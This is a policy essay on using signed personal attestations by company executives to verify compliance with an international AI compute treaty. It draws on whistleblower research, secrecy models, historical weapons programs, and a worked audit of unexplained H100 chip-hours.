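She should now refuse if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that somebody else will speak. With five signers and a q of 10 percent, the chance that at least one of the other four speaks is 34 percent, which is just enough for her to refuse. With four signers, the chance is 27 percent, so she lies.

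Signers will all refuse to sign a false statement if they expect each other to refuse, and will all lie if they expect each other to stay silent. An executive who wants false signatures will therefore tell each signer that the others have already agreed. The verifier can make this claim less convincing by collecting the signatures privately on the same day, so that no signer can show a colleague what she signed before the colleague decides.

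### After the first false signature

The problem with this argument is that a signer who has lied once is guilty herself. If she signed falsely in April and refuses to sign again in July, the verifier will ask why and may discover the earlier lie.

Suppose a law has already cut the cost of refusing to $2 million. Suppose also that refusing in July brings a 40 percent chance of conviction for the April statement, while a second lie raises her total chance of conviction only from 5 to 8 percent. If nobody else speaks, her expected costs are:

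| | April, before she has lied | July, after one false signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign falsely | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Refuse | $2 million | $22 million |

The law that made her refuse in April barely deters her in July. Longer sentences give her even more reason to lie. If S doubles to $100 million, lying in July costs her $8 million and refusing costs $42 million, so the advantage of lying grows from $18 million to $34 million. A harsh penalty deters people who haven't yet lied, but it gives people who have lied more reason to keep quiet. HealthSouth's finance chief was in this position, already guilty when he first had to certify the accounts.

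Criminals use shared guilt deliberately. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) describe how people who break a rule can show one another evidence of it. Each can then denounce the others, and the threat of punishment, which the police unknowingly provide, makes them trustworthy partners. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little, 2021) shows in a formal model that a political leader can get more honest reports from subordinates by holding compromising information about them. This also has drawbacks for the leader, since the information may leak and subordinates' reputations suffer if people know the organization works this way.

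A signed, dated false attestation is compromising information about the signer, even if it doesn't concern a forbidden run. If a form makes an executive swear that she personally tested the logging on every cluster, and she skipped one, her boss can use that against her when he later wants her to tell a bigger lie. This is a good reason to keep attestations short, since a form with a hundred trivial items would probably lead nearly every signer to make a false statement within a year.

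### Letting signers back out

One remedy is a correction window, such as a rule that a signer who corrects a false attestation within 30 days faces no prosecution for it. This would help someone who signed under pressure and soon regretted it. But it would also let a signer lie, wait to see whether the verifier noticed, and correct the lie only if it did. The window should therefore close as soon as the verifier asks about the matter. One federal perjury statute has a similar rule for witnesses who take back false testimony. Courts mostly require them to do so before the lie has substantially affected the case and before it looks likely to be exposed.

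A 30-day window would have closed by July, when the signer in the example has to decide again. A window of several months would still be open, but she could lie at little risk until it closed. It seems better to offer full protection for a prompt correction and a much shorter sentence for a late one.

Immunity for the first signer to confess would encourage signers to correct older lies. In July, a signer with immunity would lose only the $2 million cost of refusing, less than the $4 million cost of lying again, so she would confess even if she expected everyone else to stay silent. If refusing still cost $10 million, she would confess only if she saw at least a 29 percent chance that a colleague would otherwise confess before her. Immunity therefore works much better when her pay is also protected.

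US antitrust prosecutors have used this approach against price-fixing cartels since 1993. The first company to confess before an investigation begins avoids prosecution, and so do its cooperating employees. Applications rose from about one a year under an earlier, less certain policy to more than one a month. The increase shows that guilty people will race to confess when they trust the promise of immunity, although it doesn't show how many cartels stayed hidden.

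The person with the most to lose may be the first to confess, so a chief executive who ordered the run and pressed four subordinates to lie about it could go free and testify against them. An AI law should deny immunity to anyone who ordered the violation or pressured others to sign. It could also offer smaller penalty reductions to the second and third people who confess, because otherwise they would have a reason to stay silent once someone else had confessed.

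Rotating the signers tackles the problem differently, by bringing in people who have not lied yet. If the same five people sign every quarter and all of them lie in the first, they will probably keep lying, so the chance of a refusal over the year stays near 41 percent. If five new people sign each quarter, twenty people have to agree, and the chance rises to 88 percent. (Both figures assume a q of 10 percent and independent signers.)

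A company could undo this by rotating the job among loyal people, so the verifier should draw the names at random. But a random draw could miss the best-informed person, who may have run the clusters for five years, and a newcomer might unknowingly sign a false statement. A sensible compromise would be to keep the chief executive and the head of infrastructure as permanent signers and add a few engineers at random each quarter.

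### Who exposes corporate fraud

All these figures depend on q, which was only assumed to be 10 percent. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find who started the chain of events that exposed the alleged fraud. Often it was not the person who became famous. For example, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, rather than the employee Sherron Watkins.

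Among the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

Employees exposed more of these frauds than the SEC did, but few compared with the number they probably knew about. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If twenty employees knew about each of these frauds, a 17 percent chance of exposure would imply a q of only about 1 percent. That estimate would probably be lower if the study could include undiscovered frauds. Attestation might raise q, because a signer has to answer a direct question and most of these employees never had to. But a law that relied on twenty signers with a q of 1 percent would fail about four times in five.

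The study also shows how large R can be. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost much of their former role. Many said they wouldn't speak up again. James Bingham exposed fraud at Xerox, and his lawyer said Bingham would never work in corporate America again.

Legal protection for employees' jobs does not seem to have helped much. After Sarbanes-Oxley introduced it, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18 to 13 percent. Fewer employees may not have spoken up, however, because auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period and the numbers are small. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is little comfort to someone whose colleagues shun them, and none if the company then goes bankrupt. A law that protects signers who refuse may therefore reduce R by less than its drafters hope,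 unless it also replaces the pay and shares those signers lose.

Rewards worked better. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in healthcare, where the government is a big customer and whistleblowers can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The difference remained after controlling for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. Weak lawsuits were also less common in healthcare, which suggests that rewards did not attract many false accusations. In three settled cases, the employees received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though such suits could take five or ten years. Each payment was more than the $10 million that the signer in the example loses by refusing.

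The evidence on shared guilt is mixed. Fear of their own liability seems to have helped prompt 35 percent of the named employees to speak up, so the threat of prosecution can push people to speak as well as to stay silent. In one case that supports the idea of rotation, a new chief executive at a company called ICG resigned a few months after he arrived and forced it to reveal its misconduct. The researchers found no similar cases among subordinates, who could protect their reputations more easily by finding another job and saying nothing.

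### How long a secret can last

An agreement might not need attestations at all if large secrets came out on their own. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how quickly this happens. If N people keep a secret for t years, and each has a chance r of giving it away in any year, his formula for the chance of exposure is

1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − r)^N

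Like the formula for several signers, this assumes that people act independently. Grimes estimated r from three secrets that insiders had exposed, by supposing that each had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did:

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Chance per person per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US National Security Agency's (NSA) PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
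| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

Using the lowest rate, he calculated that no more than about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 percent chance of exposure. He concluded that a faked moon landing, which he assumed would have involved all 411,000 NASA employees, would have come out within about four years.

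A forbidden training run would involve far fewer people. With 470 participants, the number of listed contributors to GPT-5, Grimes's formula gives a 0.2 percent chance of exposure within a year at his lowest leak rate and about 10 percent at his highest. With 20 participants, the chance is below half a percent even at the highest rate. On these estimates, a verifier has very little reason to wait for a leak, although Grimes's paper is well known for showing that big conspiracies get exposed.

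The numbers are also uncertain. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. To be generous to the conspirators, Grimes also deliberately underestimated the rate of exposure per person by counting whole institutions, although most NSA employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only the FBI's 28 hair analysts had known about the bad science there, his method would give a rate of about 0.4 percent per person per year, nearly twenty times his estimate for that case. Twenty people would then have an 8 percent chance of exposure within a year. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

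Critics also found a mathematical mistake. Grimes (2016) acknowledged in *Correction* that the original formula works only while the number of conspirators stays constant. The magazine Little Atoms, which criticized the error, conceded that it hardly changed his conclusions.

Hagen makes two further objections that matter more for an AI agreement. The first, which he reports from the philosopher M Dentith, is that the people who exposed these three secrets were not conspirators. The FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst, for example, exposed misconduct he had taken no part in. This fits the calculation for the false signature in April, because a person who has done nothing wrong can speak at much less risk.

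The other objection is that a leak often changes nothing. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress got involved, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents seven years later. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. A signer who refuses has an advantage over both men, because her signature will be missing from a document that goes to a verifier whose job is to ask why. She would still need proof, so the law should let her give the verifier the logs that led to her refusal.

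## Do attestations deter a violation that the state itself orders?

A signer who takes her logs to the verifier relies on her own government to protect her and to prosecute the colleagues who lied. If the violation is state-directed, meaning that her government ordered it or is protecting it, the government will probably do neither. Suppose the US president secretly orders a company to train a model above the treaty's limit, and the company's chief executive attests that no such training run took place. The false attestation is a crime, but the prosecutors who could charge the chief executive work for an attorney general whom the president can dismiss.

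### Four ways to shield a signer

The simplest way for a state to protect a signer who follows its order is not to prosecute her. Even a later government that disapproves of what happened may decline to prosecute. In 2009 the Obama administration, which had renounced the CIA's harsh interrogation methods, promised not to prosecute interrogators who had relied in good faith on the Justice Department's advice that the methods were legal. Such advice also weakens the case against a signer, because it is hard to prove that she acted willfully if her own government told her she was obeying the law.

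A president can also pardon her. In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to help rebels in Nicaragua. Clair George, who had run the CIA's covert operations, gave Congress false testimony about the affair. In December 1992, a jury convicted him of perjury and making a false statement, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned him about two weeks later. But a pardon can't cover a crime that nobody has committed yet, so an executive who has to sign again next quarter has only the promise of a future pardon. A pardon also doesn't cover crimes under state or foreign law.

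Secrecy can end a case before trial. Prosecutors charged Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, with lying about his part in the same affair. He needed classified information for his defense, the attorney general refused to release it, and in 1989 the judge dismissed the case. An executive charged with hiding a military training run could also ask for classified information.

Finally, the legislature can exempt her. Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Paragraph 3, which dates from 1977, lifts these duties for anyone who cooperates with a federal agency on a national security matter, under several conditions:

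- The head of the agency must issue a specific written directive, under the president's authority, that sets out the facts.
- The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing.
- Every October, the agency must send the intelligence committees of Congress a summary of its directives.

The exemption does not mention the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, which came 25 years later. An executive whose company leaves a secret contract out of its books must still certify that the accounts fairly present the company's condition, and that certification could be false if the contract is large enough to matter. A similar exemption in an AI law would do more damage. If a directive let a company leave a military training run out of its logs, the chief executive could truthfully attest that the company had kept every record the law required.

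Congress can also grant immunity afterwards. After the September 11 attacks, telephone companies helped the NSA monitor communications without warrants, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits. One suit used documents from Mark Klein, the AT&T technician. In 2008 Congress required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified, for example, that the president had authorized the program and that the government had assured the company in writing that it was legal. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2011. The immunity covered only civil suits, but those had been the companies' main worry.

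An executive who signs falsely for her government can therefore expect protection even if no exemption exists on the day she signs.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. When members began exchanging information each year in 1987, the Soviet Union took part but did not report the weapons.

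The state made those declarations, and no treaty required Biopreparat's scientists to make personal attestations. The case therefore doesn't test attestations directly, but it shows what a signer would have faced. Ken Alibek, who rose to be Biopreparat's second-in-command, recalled in his memoir that when he started work, a KGB officer told him about the treaty and said the Americans had signed it too and were surely lying. Alibek believed him, and a scientist who thinks the other side is cheating can see signing a false statement as patriotic.

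The first senior insider to reveal the Soviet biological weapons program was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989. Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people, about as many as Grimes counted at the NSA. An insider exposed the NSA's PRISM program after six years, while Biopreparat's secret lasted about fifteen. Two cases prove little, but one would expect this difference if Soviet staff could not safely talk to a journalist or travel.

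Other witnesses spoke out only after the state had collapsed. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and the KGB confiscated the medical records. Two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes that showed the victims had inhaled the anthrax. They published their findings in 1993, little more than a year after the Soviet Union dissolved.

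### Signed denials in Iraq

Iraq is a closer test, because Saddam Hussein's government reportedly made staff in its weapons industry sign statements that they held no banned documents or materials. It is unclear how many people signed or exactly what they signed. The penalties came from the regime, so they gave employees a reason to fear Saddam rather than the UN inspectors.

At least one senior Iraqi scientist did hide evidence. In 1992 Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on uranium centrifuges, buried plans and parts for a centrifuge in his garden. He later said he had been ordered to do so. He handed them to American officials in June 2003, after Saddam had fallen. If he signed a denial in between, it was false and did not help anyone find the material.

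Most of the other denials were probably true by then. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. But honest signatures did not persuade the American and British governments, which assumed that Saddam's staff would sign whatever he wanted.

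A signature tells the verifier something only if a false one is harder to get than a true one. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is cheating, and then receives attestations from all twenty people who would know. Suppose also that an honest state always gets all twenty signatures, and that signers in a cheating state decide independently. The verifier's new estimate depends on how likely each signer is to refuse to lie:

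| Chance that each signer refuses to lie | Chance that a cheating state gets all twenty signatures | Chance that the state is cheating, given all twenty signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 5% |
| 1% | 82% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 30% |

The signatures are strong evidence of compliance in the first row, but in the last row, which is probably closest to Saddam's Iraq, they are almost no evidence of it, even if they are true.

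### Inspection by the people

During the Cold War, several American researchers thought that citizens could help catch violations by their own governments. A RAND paper, *Psychological inspection* (1960), proposed detecting violations through the people who knew about them rather than by searching places.

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, called his version "inspection by the people". He estimated that the 200 to 400 large missiles needed to devastate a big country would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years to build, and reasoned that a single defector could expose the project. Citizens would have a legal duty to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would protect them and help them leave the country. They could report by ordinary mail, and the inspectors would constantly post test letters to themselves to check whether any went missing or were opened.

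Lewis Bohn, quoted by Rotblat (1993) in *Societal Verification*, proposed that the treaty require every government to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to keep knowledge of a violation secret from the inspectors. Governments would also have to publicize the law, and failing to do so would itself be a major violation. Another proposal of the period had inspectors regularly question leading scientists and engineers. If they answered under oath, the two proposals together would be very close to a personal attestation. They would also go further, because under Bohn's law an engineer who knew of a violation and kept quiet would commit a crime even before anyone asked her to sign.

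These plans offered informants several incentives. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million, which the accused government would have to pay. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a rule that would give informants rewards and grant them and their families asylum. Bansak (2012) describes the schemes as proposals for an international network of citizen reporting and whistleblowing.

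Melman's volume also contains a poll from March 1958, which asked people in six countries about a worldwide inspection organization:

| Country | Favored a duty to report secret weapons-making | Would report it themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 54% | 50% |
| France | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 86% | 73% |
| India | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 80% | 83% |

Scientists and engineers, who would be the most useful witnesses, were more willing to report than other groups. Rotblat gives the shares as 84 percent and 69 percent.

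These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, noticed that the question asked whether people would report "someone" who was secretly making forbidden weapons. Many respondents may have pictured a criminal gang rather than their own army. Telling a pollster that one would report a violation also carries no risk. Melman himself did not expect everyone who said yes to act, but he thought that even half of them would be a great help.

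### The objections at the time

Melman admitted that his plan might not work in the Soviet Union, where people could not safely criticize the government. A state that ruled by terror could force its citizens to keep a secret they hated, and inspectors there would have to rely almost entirely on their own monitoring. He also worried that people might keep a secret willingly. Much of the population of Weimar Germany sympathized with the country's secret rearmament after the First World War.

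Portnoy's most important objection to the law Bohn wanted was that it could conflict with secrecy laws, which were severe in both superpowers. He expected that an engineer who was required by one law to report a secret program and forbidden by another to reveal it would do nothing. The case of Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, suggests that Portnoy was right to worry. In 1992 Mirzayanov revealed that his institute had developed the Novichok nerve agents. Russian authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets and kept the case going until 1994, although Russia had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in the meantime.

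Portnoy raised practical problems too. A hostile government could stop an informant from collecting her reward or leaving the country. Many workers would not recognize a violation, because they made one component and did not know what it was for. A few scientists and politicians might assemble three or four suitcase-sized nuclear warheads with hardly any witnesses. Mistaken or deliberately false reports could also overwhelm the inspectors or set off one crisis after another.

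The last of these problems seems manageable. Portnoy pointed out that the European Commission on Human Rights had received more than 4,600 complaints from individuals since 1953. It dismissed about 95 percent without asking the accused government to comment, and sent about 18 cases to higher bodies. He suggested that a rival power could screen the reports against its own intelligence. This would put the informant at risk if the rival's files leaked, but it would give a country with good satellites a reason to read every report.

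In 1960, a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would turn whole populations into inspectors. Khrushchev replied, "I am ready to undersign such a proposal at any time." Portnoy treats this as a reason to test Soviet willingness with a formal offer. But Khrushchev may have seen little risk in agreeing because he did not expect Soviet citizens to report anything.

The idea faded during the Cold War. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a workshop report, attributes this to American worries about spying and to the growth of surveillance technology that states kept to themselves. Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, revived the idea in the early 1990s. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons considered a "Rotblat clause" that would have protected citizens who reported violations, but did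 not agree on it. Because the nuclear-armed states had boycotted the talks, the governments unwilling to give their citizens this right were ones without nuclear weapons.

Rotblat had used Iraq as his example, but later events weakened his argument. He had argued that if Saddam joined a disarmament treaty, Iraq would have to accept monitoring offices in the country, which would make it easier for Iraqis to report violations. Inspectors did have offices in Baghdad for most of the 1990s, and Iraq still hid much of its biological weapons program until 1995. That August, Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons industry, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted far more and handed over a huge collection of documents. Kamel returned to Iraq six months later, and the regime had him killed within days.

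When inspectors returned in late 2002, they had the right to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews, but never used it. The first people they approached in Baghdad refused to speak without an Iraqi official in the room. In February 2003 Saddam issued a decree that banned individuals and companies from making weapons of mass destruction. This was part of what Bohn had wanted, but nobody could have safely reported Saddam under it.

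### Prosecution by a later government

The sponsors of a secret program eventually lose power, and their successors sometimes prosecute those involved. East German law had allowed border guards to shoot people who tried to escape. After reunification, German courts rejected that law as a defense and convicted guards and their superiors. Egon Krenz, the last communist leader, was sentenced to six and a half years in 1997. But the courts reasoned that no state could legalize such killings. A training run above a numerical limit is not obviously wrong in the same way, so a signer with a written exemption would have a much better defense than Krenz had.

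Trials over secret weapons programs are rarer. South Africa's new democratic government prosecuted Wouter Basson, who had led the apartheid state's chemical and biological weapons program. The judge threw out several of the most serious charges because they concerned crimes abroad, and acquitted him of the rest in 2002. Russia did not prosecute the leaders of Biopreparat. Its director, Yuri Kalinin, stayed in charge for years after President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program existed.

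In the United States, time limits would also protect a signer. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges for perjury or a false statement. If a president serves eight years, the deadline for charging an executive who lied for him in the first three would pass before the president left office, unless Congress extended it or prosecutors could charge a continuing conspiracy. An AI law could avoid this by starting the five-year period when the verifier learns of the lie.

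Suppose the law does so, and the executive sees a 30 percent chance that a hostile successor takes office and learns what she did, a 50 percent chance that it then prosecutes, and a 50 percent chance that a jury convicts. The earlier examples put the cost of a conviction at $50 million and the cost of refusing at $10 million. Her overall chance of conviction is 7.5 percent, so lying costs her $3.75 million on average, and she lies. Her government can also threaten to prosecute her for revealing secrets if she refuses. Even if she were sure of being convicted either way, with equal prison terms, lying would cost her less than refusing.

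### Arrests and sanctions abroad

Foreign prosecutors don't answer to the signer's government, but they usually need some connection between the crime and their own country. Without a treaty like the Harvard Sussex draft, few of them could charge an American or Chinese executive over a lie she told at home. An AI agreement might create that connection by having her send the attestation abroad. If it went to a verifier with offices in Vienna, Austria could make it a crime to deceive the verifier there. An executive of a private company would also find it harder than a government minister to claim immunity, although her government might argue that she had acted on its behalf.

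The case of Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, shows what could happen. Canada arrested her at Vancouver airport in December 2018, after the United States accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. She spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver, which would worry any executive who travels. But China detained two Canadians within days of her arrest. In September 2021 she reached an agreement with prosecutors in which she accepted that she had made untrue statements to the bank. China released the two Canadians as soon as she was allowed to go home, and the prosecutors later dropped the charges.

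Sanctions are easier to impose than criminal penalties because they don't require an arrest or a trial. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok agent in 2020, the European Union banned six senior Russian officials from entering and froze any assets they held there. Such officials may keep little money in Europe, but an AI researcher with a foreign degree, shares in American companies and friends at foreign universities has much more to lose.

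A government can protect someone who signed an attestation from arrest abroad by keeping her at home. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. But she then loses the freedom to travel, which is part of the penalty, before any prosecution. If she resents that, she may become a less reliable accomplice.

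### Missing names and wider circles

A refusal can reveal something even if no court hears about it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Rotblat wanted to look for the same clue deliberately, using a register of scientists that recorded when they changed jobs or stopped publishing. For attestations, the register would be the list of signers. The verifier could ask to meet anyone who dropped off the list, in another country if necessary.

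A state can refuse such a meeting. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define failure to cooperate as a violation in itself, so the verifier would not have to prove that a forbidden run took place. This seems essential if the state is the suspect. It would have helped only partly in Iraq, because people who agree to an interview and then say what the regime wants have technically cooperated.

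Attestations also force a state to involve more people. The president in the first example could otherwise deal only with the executive who controls the chips, but attestations mean he also needs a false statement from each signer. Each signer will probably want a lawyer's opinion and something in writing. An exemption like section 13(b)(3) adds an agency head and members of two congressional committees. Any of these people might object, and the written directive could later show who gave the order. A government can reduce this risk by picking signers for loyalty, but it can't easily choose which opposition members sit on those committees.

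The state could avoid the signers by running the project in a military data center with its own staff. Every attestation from the companies would then be true. How difficult this would be for the state depends on the limit. An army could buy the thousand or so chips needed to break the draft treaty's limit within two weeks, without help from a frontier developer. To train a model larger than today's best, it would probably need a company's clusters and many of its researchers, whose names are on the verifier's list.

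### Open and authoritarian states

The same signature is therefore worth more in some countries than in others:

| | Open state | Authoritarian state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might prosecute later | The next administration, after an election | Usually nobody until the regime falls |
| What a refusal costs | Her job, and perhaps a trial for revealing secrets | Possibly her freedom or life, and her family's safety |
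| Whom she can tell | Courts, legislators, journalists and the verifier | The verifier, if she can reach it unobserved |
| What a foreign penalty costs her | A good deal, if she travels or invests abroad | The same, unless the state already keeps her at home |
| Who must help to hide the order | Lawyers, officials and perhaps legislators from rival parties | Officials who depend on the same leaders |

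The difference between open and autocratic states is not absolute. The NSA kept its warrantless surveillance secret for about four years in an open state, and some researchers whom Portnoy cites expected autocracies to produce more informants than democracies, because more people would hate the government. Pasechnik and Kamel both came from dictatorships, but they had to leave their countries before informing, and few engineers with families would take that risk over a compute limit.

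This creates a problem for an agreement between the United States and China. If both countries collect the same signatures, the American ones will constrain their government more, and American negotiators will notice. Portnoy faced a similar imbalance when he discussed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Satellites could not distinguish these from missiles with one warhead. In his approach, evidence of American compliance would come mainly from the openness of American society, and evidence of Soviet compliance from a ban on missile tests that other countries could detect from outside. Citizens' reports would supplement both.

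An AI agreement could do the same by relying more on chip monitoring and inspections in China. China might reasonably object to stricter inspections than its rival accepts. The simplest answer would be to apply the same technical checks to both countries, but treat a full set of Chinese signatures as weak evidence of compliance and take any missing signature very seriously.

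## What would a workable attestation for an AI agreement say?

A missing signature is a useful warning only if an honest executive could have signed. An attestation should therefore consist of facts that the executive can check before signing and the verifier can check afterwards. The model attestation below is based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and limits further training of any AI model that predates the agreement to 10^23 FLOP.

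The limit on further training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so a treaty cannot withdraw them, and the limit is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

### The wording

| Subject | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Chips | "Annex A lists every AI chip that the company owned, rented or used this quarter, in any country, directly or through anyone else." |
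| Chip-hours | "Annex B divides those chips' time into training, other work, idle time and repairs, and gives the number of hours we cannot explain." |
| Training runs | "Annex C lists every training run above 10^22 FLOP. Except as listed, no run broke the limits in the agreement." |
| Automated work | "Annex D lists every training job that an AI system started without a named person's approval." |
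| Concealment | "Nobody has told me to hide or mislabel any use of these chips, and I have not told anyone else to." |
| Inquiry | "I took the steps in Annex E before signing. I have attached, unedited, every statement I relied on." |
| Completeness | "I know of no fact that makes this attestation misleading." |

The list of chips includes rented ones so that the company can't hide a run elsewhere behind a literally true statement about its own data centers. The list also gives the verifier a total from which to subtract the company's reported uses. Scher and Thiergart call this method "compute accounting". The company records what its chips did and shows that too few hours are left over for a violation. A signer who wants to hide a run then has to invent another use for the chips, which leaves more false records for somebody to find. The clause has the signer report unexplained hours because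 every large cluster will have some, and honest staff would otherwise have to make up a reason for them.

The verifier can compare the list of training runs with its own approvals. Under the draft treaty, the company's government must submit the code, the data and a compute estimate before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. A run listed in the annex without an approval is a violation the company has admitted. Linked runs should count as one. The draft counts low-precision operations at full value, so a company cannot lower its total by switching number formats.

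The concealment clause covers something every signer knows for certain. It also makes an executive liable for ordering a cover-up even if the hidden run failed or stayed just under the limit. The completeness clause covers answers that are literally true but misleading. It is the only clause with a knowledge qualifier, because nobody can rule out facts they don't know about.

The model attestation does not say that the company or its AI models are "safe", because prosecutors could almost never prove such a statement false and an executive could sign it without checking anything. Signers also do not have to swear to the company's intentions, because the draft treaty presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

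Chips, hours and runs are matters of plain fact, so recklessness should be enough to convict someone who signs a false statement about them.

### Who signs

| Signer | What she is in a position to know | What she attests to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | What the company bought, rented and agreed to do | All seven clauses |
| Head of training | Which runs took place, and which saved model each started from | Training runs, automated work |
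| Head of computing infrastructure | How many chips there are, and which job used each one | Chips, chip-hours, automated work |
| Security chief | Who bypassed the scheduler, changed a log or misused an account | Chip-hours, automated work |
| Embedded officer | Whether the others made their inquiries, and who refused to sign | Inquiry |

All five would also sign the clauses on concealment, inquiry and completeness. The chief executive would sign everything because two departments could otherwise both omit a fact. For example, the training and infrastructure departments might each assume that the other had counted a rented cluster.

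The embedded officer checks the chip count but does not vouch for it, because if she had signed for it last quarter, she would have a reason to defend it this quarter. The finance chief does not sign the attestation, but she should supply a sub-certification listing chip purchases and cloud bills, since a rented cluster may appear in her accounts before anyone in infrastructure hears about it. Baker and colleagues suggest financial audits as a supplementary check for a similar reason.

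### Deadlines, refusals and delivery

The attestation should cover a quarter, because the draft treaty already requires each state to update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days. The signers could have 30 days after the quarter ends to make their inquiries. The law should require them to at least read the usage logs of every cluster, compare a random sample of jobs with the original requests, question the engineer in charge of each cluster, and read every open security report.

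A quarterly attestation is too slow to stop a violation. At an optimistic but realistic speed, 10,000 H100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and the company might not have to sign an attestation for another four months. The draft treaty requires a state that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it. The law should give the company the same duty, with a deadline of perhaps 24 hours.

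Each signer should have 30 days to make corrections, but that period should end early if the verifier asks about the matter. She should also be able to refuse to sign without losing her job, pay or shares. If she refuses, the company must submit the attestation with her line blank.

The company should send identical copies to the national authority and the international body on the same day. In the United States, the federal false-statement law applies to the copy sent to the national authority. Sending the other copy directly to the international body prevents the national authority from changing an awkward figure or holding the document back.

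### The missing 1.1 million chip-hours

Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s for a 90-day quarter, which is 21.6 million chip-hours. It can show what the chips were doing for 20.5 million of those hours. The other 1.1 million, about 5 percent of the total, are unaccounted for.

A formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the amount of training these hours could buy: multiply the chip's peak speed by its utilization (the share of that speed it really achieves), the number of seconds and the number of chips. The draft treaty puts an H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, and it can do about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

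| Number format and utilization | Training that 1.1 million chip-hours could buy | Chip-hours needed for 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit, 20% | 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,400,000 |
| 16-bit, 40% | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 |
| 8-bit, 50% | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 281,000 |

The verifier should use the last row, which matches the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their example. At that speed, the gap is large enough for almost four runs at the limit, so the verifier cannot dismiss it as a rounding error.

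The head of computing infrastructure has to answer first. Suppose she gives this account:

| Explanation | Chip-hours | How the verifier could test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 chips were awaiting repair all quarter | 432,000 | Find the chips by serial number and read the repair records |
| The whole site shut down for two days | 480,000 | Look for a two-day drop in the site's power use |
| Chips sat idle between jobs, and nobody kept a record | 188,000 | Compare power readings with the scheduler's log, rack by rack |

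The repairs are fairly easy to check. Inspectors should insist on seeing the chips, because the draft treaty treats a broken chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction. The shutdown is even easier to check, because a site of this size uses about 10 megawatts when running, and its meter should show almost nothing for 48 hours. A reading of 10 megawatts would be a serious problem for the head of infrastructure, because the whole site could have completed a forbidden run in that time.

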